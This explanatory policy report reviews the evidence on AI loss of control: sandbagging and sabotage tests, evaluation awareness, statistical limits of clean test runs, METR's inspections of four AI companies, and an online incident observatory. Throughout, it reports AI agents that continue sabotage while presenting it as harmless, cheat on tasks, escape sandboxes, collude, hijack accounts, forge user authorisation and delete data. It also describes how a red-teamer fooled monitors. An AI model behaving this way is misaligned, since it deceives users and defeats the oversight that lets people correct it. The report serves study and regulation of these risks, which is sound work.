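Whether a model can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, is a separate question from whether it does so unprompted. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise makes two separate claims, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low.

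Capability tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR therefore couldn't use the tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need harder ones. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

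Cheating also makes capability results harder to interpret, because a model that cheats has not shown the skill being tested. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own capability tests, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure from an outside service, so a test meant to measure capability gave evidence about the model's propensity.

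AISI has also tested propensity directly, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Testers wrote 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and carries out a safety project without human help. Some of the projects would threaten the model's continued operation. None of the four Claude models tested sabotaged the research unprompted.

In a second test, AISI gave each model a work history in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the project. Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

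AISI considers the second test less direct evidence because a model may never encounter such a history in real use. But companies run several models on the same project, and one model can inherit another's work, as some of AISI's agents did in July.

### How good is the evidence?

The most systematic attempt to grade such experiments is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that researchers consider necessary for an AI system to seek power and escape control. Three reviewers independently scored each study on three kinds of validity:

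- construct validity, or whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as deception and not memorised text;
- content validity, or whether it covers the whole property;
- external validity, or whether the result carries over to real use.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". If most scores were "proceed with caution", the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result supported it or counted against it. If most were "reasonable", the rating was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 ratings. The reviewers then checked how the ratings would have changed if they had scored more strictly or more generously.

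| Property | Ratings for | Ratings against | Grade | If stricter | If more generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
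| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
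| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The reviewers summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study earned a "reasonable" score for external validity. The reviewers add that a high score may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, because researchers can't responsibly recreate the real conditions, for example by giving an agent the chance to attack a working hospital.

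The incidents of 2026 accidentally supplied some of that realism, but the review covers only models released up to mid-2025. The reviewers wrote, for example, that nobody had confirmed whether reward hacking would emerge under natural conditions. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, to find out how a test was scored, comes close to confirming that it does. The grade for situational awareness is the most outdated, as later tests found it in most frontier models.

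The sample is also biased in the other direction, towards alarming findings, because the reviewers chose studies partly for their influence and striking results attract more attention than null ones. The reviewers acknowledge this and point out that the sample still received only a weak grade.

They advise regulators to keep paying for better evidence, without dismissing the risk or taking resources from better-established risks. They recommend testing whether models behave deceptively rather than asking models about themselves, because a model may answer such questions from memorised text. They also want more realistic test environments, independent testers, and monitoring and incident reporting after release.

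The reviewers say regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every risk, because a danger with complicated causes will look less well supported than a simple one even if it is just as serious. That is probably true, but this recommendation is harder to apply than the others because a lower standard could also excuse belief in a danger that doesn't exist. A regulator who lowers the standard should say in advance what result would count as evidence against the risk.

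### Combining the tests into one score

Most experiments examine one kind of behaviour at a time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combined 29 tests into a single score. They started from the idea in criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, an ability and weak control, and gave each model a score between 0 and 1 for each of three factors:

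- *misaligned motive* (M), which covers curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy;
- *harm-enabling capability* (C), which covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- *monitoring evasion* (E), which covers situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

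The overall score is M × C × E, so a model that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall. The 13 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ten from Chinese developers. Their scores ran from 0.06 to 0.17. Because the score is a product of fractions, it can be low even when its factors are not. A model with 0.55 on all three factors would score 0.17. The score also isn't a probability of losing control.

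To test whether the score predicts behavior, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. A model failed a case if it carried out the harmful act and a second model monitoring it didn't catch the act. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios. With only 13 models, the 95% range for the first figure is wide, roughly 0.54 to 0.95 by a standard calculation. Five of the models also belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent.

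GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, so capability alone didn't explain the differences. Situational awareness didn't explain them either. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.21 on sabotage and 0.18 on sandbagging, which suggests that many recognise monitoring without acting against it. Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher for misaligned motive when they reasoned at length before answering.

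A developer can also use the score to decide what to fix. One Qwen model failed 32% of the cases. Retraining it on its three worst motives cut this to 25%, and telling the monitor about the model's weaknesses cut it further, to 22%.

Regulators have good reasons not to use the score as a pass mark. Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same list of traits as the score, which makes a correlation between the two more likely. In at least one scenario, the agent was instructed to keep a secret copy of malicious code, so a failure there partly reflects obedience. All ten tests of motive use questions and answers or simulated choices, and none gives the model real tools. One test counts asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request as a sign of misaligned curiosity, although most people would want Schneier and Raghavan's genie to do this.

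The models are also older than those in the summer's incidents. A regulator could reasonably use the score to decide which models to examine first, one of the uses Huang and colleagues suggest.

### How likely is loss of control?

Neither study estimates the probability of loss of control, and experts do not agree on one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it unlikely but severe enough to prepare for. They disagree mainly about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and how much access people will give them. In the report's assessment, the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

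*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI that draws on 25 expert interviews, describes a further dispute over whether a model's misbehaviour in a staged temptation, known as a honeypot, is meaningful evidence. Sceptics worry that researchers read too much into these tests. The October review cites Summerfield and colleagues, who compare such work to the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers were too quick to see human-like abilities in their animals.

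Companies still have to make a judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents, which means its earlier alignment tests had left it too confident. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the next model, in November, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold.

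### What a clean result rules out

Testing can settle such disputes only slowly, because rare behaviour takes a very large number of runs to find. Suppose a model commits some bad act with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no bad act in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

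(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would see at least one bad act in more than 95% of such tests.

AISI's hacking test in July consisted of 122 runs. If all of them had been clean, the bound would have been 3/122, or about 2.5%. One clean run of each of the 297 sabotage scenarios would still be consistent with a rate of about 1%. A tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. Even at that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could expect ten bad acts daily.

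A small sample can easily miss rare incidents. A random sample of a few hundred of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search would very probably have missed all three incidents.

The formula also overstates what many tests show, because their runs aren't independent. Huang and colleagues' 20 versions of each scenario differ only in surface details. If a model behaved the same way in all 20 versions of a scenario, 400 clean results would provide only as much information as 20, and the bound would be about 14% instead of 0.75%.

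Testers can measure a rare bad tendency by choosing situations that are much more tempting than ordinary work, so that it appears often enough to measure. The measured rate then no longer describes ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of 9 in 43 runs for Mythos 5 in AISI's July test. That rate is therefore useful mainly for comparing models under the same conditions.

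### When a model recognises the test

One such comparison gave an encouraging result in November 2026. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement and notes that it came from controlled tests.

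A twelvefold drop is too large to dismiss as noise unless the test was very small. It could have come from better training or from *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains why newer models behaved better in their studies of the July incident.

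AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares such awareness to the way people behave differently when they know that a psychologist is watching. A model might behave well in a test in order to be released, or to avoid further training that would change it. Alternatively, if training rewards caution in anything that looks like a test, the model may simply learn to be more cautious there than elsewhere.

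This weakens the statistics above, because they assume that runs in a test resemble runs in real use. Suppose a tester records 1,000 clean runs, which would normally give an upper bound of 0.3%. If the model considered in 96% of them that it might be under test, excluding those leaves 40 clean runs, which give a bound of about 7%. This is the most pessimistic way to count, because a model may consider the possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it is in a test may behave as it would anywhere else.

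Regulators need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, but there is little public evidence on this. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

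A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias these rates in either direction. The model may behave better than usual, in which case 3.1% is too low. But it may behave worse if it decides that its surroundings, including the victims, are fake. Mythos 5 reasoned this way in the July incident. If it also did so in the weakened sandbox, the 39% is too high, and the real improvement is smaller than it looks.

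Even so, testers shouldn't excuse bad behaviour in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulated form for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations. A model's belief that a test is simulated therefore weakens a good result as evidence more than it weakens a bad one.

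In extreme cases, a good result may provide almost no evidence of alignment because the model can recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research saw so much of this evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

### More realistic tests and records of real use

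Developers can respond by making tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises using tools and data that respond as real ones would, because small inconsistencies can reveal a test. Testers can measure realism by asking a model to sort test scenarios from records of real use. If it does no better than chance, the test is realistic enough for that model. AISI's sabotage scenarios failed this standard, because every model it tested could reliably tell them from real use when asked. The standard is demanding, though, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

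Testers may also be unable to keep tests realistic enough as models improve and can notice smaller flaws. The October review reports doubts about whether realistic testing will remain feasible. Another safeguard is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers keep this reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from it. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

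Checking test results against records of real use avoids some of these problems. OpenAI tests its models, monitors them during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. A developer could compare how often a common fault, such as cheating on programming tasks, appears in tests and in real work. If the two rates are similar, the developer has more reason to trust the tests on rarer faults too. But when a test for a more serious fault finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model is free of it if the common fault is much rarer in tests than in real work. Real use also produces far more runs than any test programme, which helps with the sampling problem.

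The comparison has limits because somebody has to recognise the misbehaviour in the records, and a newly trained model has hardly any records to check. Common faults may also be a poor guide to rare ones, particularly those that appear only when an agent meets an unusual opportunity.

Until such comparisons exist, regulators can ask developers to allow for the uncertainty. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins that account for an assessment's limits. A developer could apply a margin by reporting two upper bounds for each bad act, one from all its clean runs and one from only those with no detected sign of evaluation awareness. For a model like Mythos 5.2, the second bound would be very loose, so the developer would have to rely more on security, monitoring and restricted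 access. It is harder for outsiders to demand comparisons between test results and real use, because developers hold most of the records.

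## What outside assessors found inside four AI companies

Some developers have let outsiders examine those records. The leading example is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, which covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also answered questions about non-public matters, such as how its staff used and monitored agents and how fast its models were improving.

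METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR also wrote a joint public report, which no company had the right to approve.

The exercise assessed whole companies rather than single models, an approach METR (2025) had announced the previous November. Outside assessors usually examine a model around the time of its release. By then the developer's staff may have used it for months, and assessors may never examine a model that never goes on sale. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a model of that kind.

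### Means, motive and opportunity

METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. An agent needs all three to start a rogue deployment, so a company can in principle prevent one by removing any of them.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report*, a summary of its work from March to June 2026, says that agents did best where progress is easy to check, as in finding software flaws or rebuilding an existing program. They finished projects of this sort that would take a human expert days or weeks. On a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

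The agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. An agent needs those skills to stay hidden. They are hard to practise because an agent can't easily find out whether a security team has noticed it, whereas it can test a program by running it.

To assess motive, METR looked mainly at what agents had done when nobody was trying to provoke them. It put little weight on staged temptations and propensity tests, and so avoided much of the dispute over what such tests mean. On METR's longer tasks, agents had cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed.

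METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It scored each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the breakdown:

| Source of the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
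| Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes about new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Participating companies, anonymously | 2 |

The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of the 44 incidents, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the operator had applied it.

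Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The 44 incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. For the other incidents, it relied mostly on what companies had chosen to publish. None of the public incidents came from Google or Meta, and nearly all came from Anthropic, probably more because of how much Anthropic discloses than because of how its models behave. A regulator who ranked companies by this count would penalise the most open one. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity, although seven of the incidents came from Anthropic's system card for that model.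 It published the grading rules and scores, so others can check the grading.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. METR reviewed information about the models' architecture and tested how models performed when they had to answer without reasoning first. It established that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read this reasoning would probably work. The companies' monitors had caught a lot of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could fail.

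In the most direct test, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still judged that the models of the time would find this very hard, because a model would have to plan the attack in writing. The monitors would have raised an alarm almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's own notes.

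This reassurance holds only while people can read what models write. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told a Senate hearing on 30 September that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was partly not English and that people could not fully understand. He said there was no reliable technical solution (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

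The evidence on opportunity is strongest for Anthropic because it was the only company where a METR researcher tested the monitors from inside for the spring report. METR has since also red-teamed OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### The conclusion, and what happened in July

METR concluded that in February and March, agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. "Plausibly" means that METR could not rule one out, not that one had occurred. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

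METR expected the upper limit to rise substantially "in the coming months". METR also warned of collusion between AIs, according to the Substack essay *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. OpenAI's agents had begun to cooperate a week before the report came out. Liu reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the September hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July test, and that those on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

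METR was right that the danger was growing, but the events of July don't clearly test its forecast about rogue deployments, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, though it didn't know what they were doing. The damage came from an authorised test that staff had decided to let continue, whereas an official who read the report in May would have worried about agents hiding in a company's computers.

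METR's account of motive held up better. The agents were again trying to look successful at a hard task, and Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that effort. The spring findings gave less warning that some agents would sacrifice their own results to help others. The agents also did not inform on one another, and Platformer reports that METR's search of the July records found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to the hacking.

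The upper limit also held, as far as anyone can tell. OpenAI stopped the agents within days once it made that a priority. But METR had estimated how agents would fare against a company that was looking for them. For most of the ten weeks before that, OpenAI was not looking, and it had not applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to those runs. METR was right that routine monitoring would catch such behaviour "if applied", and a regulator should have asked each company whether it was applying it.

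### How far a regulator can rely on such an inspection

Privileged access gives assessors what they can't get by testing public models, most importantly unreleased models and the companies' knowledge of how staff use them. METR says this access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work needed.

METR still criticises the companies that cooperate with it. In the same month as the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated research, and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In November, after seeing a private version of the company's next assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from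 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

The terms of the spring exercise still limit what a regulator can conclude from it. Any company could have left without public notice until it approved the release of its information, and a company with something serious to hide would have had a strong reason to do so. The results therefore describe only the four companies that agreed to take part and stayed, and can't be extended to xAI or to any Chinese developer.

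The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Two of the 44 incidents are anonymous, so an official would not know which company to contact about them. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a regulator with few inspectors would want such comparisons to decide which company to visit first.

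METR says it accepted this because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. That is reasonable for an assessor working at the companies' invitation, but a public inspector would want to record such claims, because a weak suspicion about one company may look stronger once a similar one turns up at another.

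METR also took some evidence on trust. It judged whether a model's written reasoning was a reliable guide partly from the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Nothing suggests that these statements were false, but a company that misleads a voluntary assessor risks embarrassment, whereas misleading a government inspector may be illegal.

METR assessed only whether agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, so its conclusion does not cover criminals who misuse a model or agents that customers run. The conclusion also covers only one month. If a company had deployed a more capable model or switched off a monitor on 17 March, the report would not reflect the change.

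### Who gets to see the evidence

In later exercises, assessors with more access did not always publish more. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

METR then had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

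Anthropic explained that it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since a regulator worried about rogue models would hardly want to help every developer build stronger ones. But withholding the information means readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's July investigation, objects to that kind of trust. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. She adds that publishing the evidence would let companies copy one another's safeguards and let scientists with no stake in the industry join the argument over standards. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR did not publish the prompts it used to analyse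 the July records.

A government could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to give inspectors everything and then publishing a version with the commercial secrets removed. Officials could then act on the full evidence, but this would not address Cotra's worry about who checks the evaluators. A second team with the same access could check their work, at some cost.

### What a government inspector would need

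The inspector would first need a legal right to enter, so that no company could refuse or quietly withdraw. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote after the July attack that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

METR thinks that after a serious incident, independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a deeper investigation, they would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

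A routine inspection could start with less. After July, the obvious document to demand is a list of every place where a company runs agents, showing which runs are monitored, who receives the alerts and who has the authority to stop a run. Compiling the list requires no advanced science, and it would have exposed the gap at OpenAI.

The harder questions do require science, and the methods are not settled. Cotra points out that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, so an inspector can't simply use a checklist. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. It also proposes asking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, in which case a fall in incidents would be bad news. Even the evidence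 on means is becoming less dependable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

An inspector would need its own budget for computing. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access to models from companies, including for its own research and engineering. A public body that depended on such free access would find it awkward to lose.

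It would also need strong security, because it would hold the secrets of several rival companies. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. In an August account, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treats both incidents as near misses.

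Finally, the inspector would have to come back often. METR planned to repeat its exercise in late 2026 and lists another for August to October. At OpenAI, only 60 days passed between the first agent's note and the break-in at Hugging Face, so even two visits a year could have missed the whole episode. Between visits, a company would also have to tell the inspector when it starts using a much more capable model internally or stops monitoring a group of agents.

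## Looking for rogue behaviour in systems already in use

Inspections cover only the companies that allow them, and only for the length of the visit. Regulators can also look for rogue behaviour from outside, in users' online posts, the connections agents make and the computers they attack. These methods don't require the developer's cooperation, although several need help from a cloud provider. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies quickly locked down their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do.

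### Incidents that users post online

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. It searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which people share their conversations with chatbots or records of an agent's work. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first five months of results. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but the observatory also collects behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

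The search collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discards the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reads each remaining post and its screenshots and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence, normally a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour that scheming explains better than ordinary error. Finally, the researchers merge posts about the same event and remove experiments.

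| Stage (12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026) | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 only just qualified, with a score of 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this.

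Some of the other cases resemble the July incidents on a small scale. After one agent's operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released the site, and told the user that they had sent the message. A Gemini agent that was allowed only to plan reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files.

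These cases come from ordinary use, so they aren't open to the objection that researchers set a trap. Evaluation awareness can still affect them, because Gemini sometimes treated a real user's request as a test and adjusted its answer.

Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, and the worst cases are weak evidence of scheming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. An agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's poor understanding of its instructions or the consequences of its actions could explain such cases better than a hidden goal.

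### How far to trust the counts

To check the scoring, two experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. That is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate that could still matter. If Opus wrongly gave a score of 5 to one in every 400 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 460 false reports, more than half of the 895. The researchers focused their own reading on the posts with the highest scores and on behaviours of special interest.

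Users can also fake screenshots or leave out what they told the agent to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is apt because a regulator can use such reports to decide what to investigate, but not to calculate how often a medicine does harm.

The people who report are not typical either. X has many technology professionals, who use programming agents more than most people do, and employees often can't publish what happens at work. A more serious bias is that users can only post what they notice. They don't report deception that fools them, so the collection over-represents clumsy deception. A rogue deployment in METR's sense may have no user to notice it.

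The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number of negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so more online discussion doesn't explain the whole rise. But people were also using many more agents. OpenClaw, a free program for running them, came out in November 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions took place, so the counts can't show whether the average session became riskier.

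Later figures need similar care. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported a sharp rise in July, and IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) lists 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 in February and March. If the observatory's method had not changed, June was unusually quiet and July returned to the earlier level. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July may also have prompted more people to post.

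The observatory is still worth its modest cost. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, included only a small fraction of their cases. Analysts can also see a post within minutes, while the EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident.

### A warning scale

Intelligence agencies often list the signs of a coming attack in advance and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt this method for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would in theory signal loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators:

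- scheming;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access rights or human helpers;
- goal misgeneralisation, or learning the wrong goal;
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

The institute describes its scale as having five warning levels, above a Level 0 for normal operation.

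| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in deployed systems, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
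| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; correction ineffective; harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already found evidence of the indicators in deployed systems by February 2026, so the starting point on the scale was at least Level 2. The observatory's cases arguably justify Level 3. The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to place because the scale separates research from deployment and does not clearly cover a test that harms an outside party. The attack combined deception, unauthorised access and measurable harm, which belong to Level 4, but it came out of a controlled test, which belongs to Level 1.

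The definition of Level 4 also leaves open whether one of its conditions is enough or all four must hold. None of the levels specifies a number of incidents or a period of time, so an official could not easily tell when to lower the warning. The indicator list is more useful for now because analysts in different organisations can file their cases under the same headings.

### Traces left by running agents

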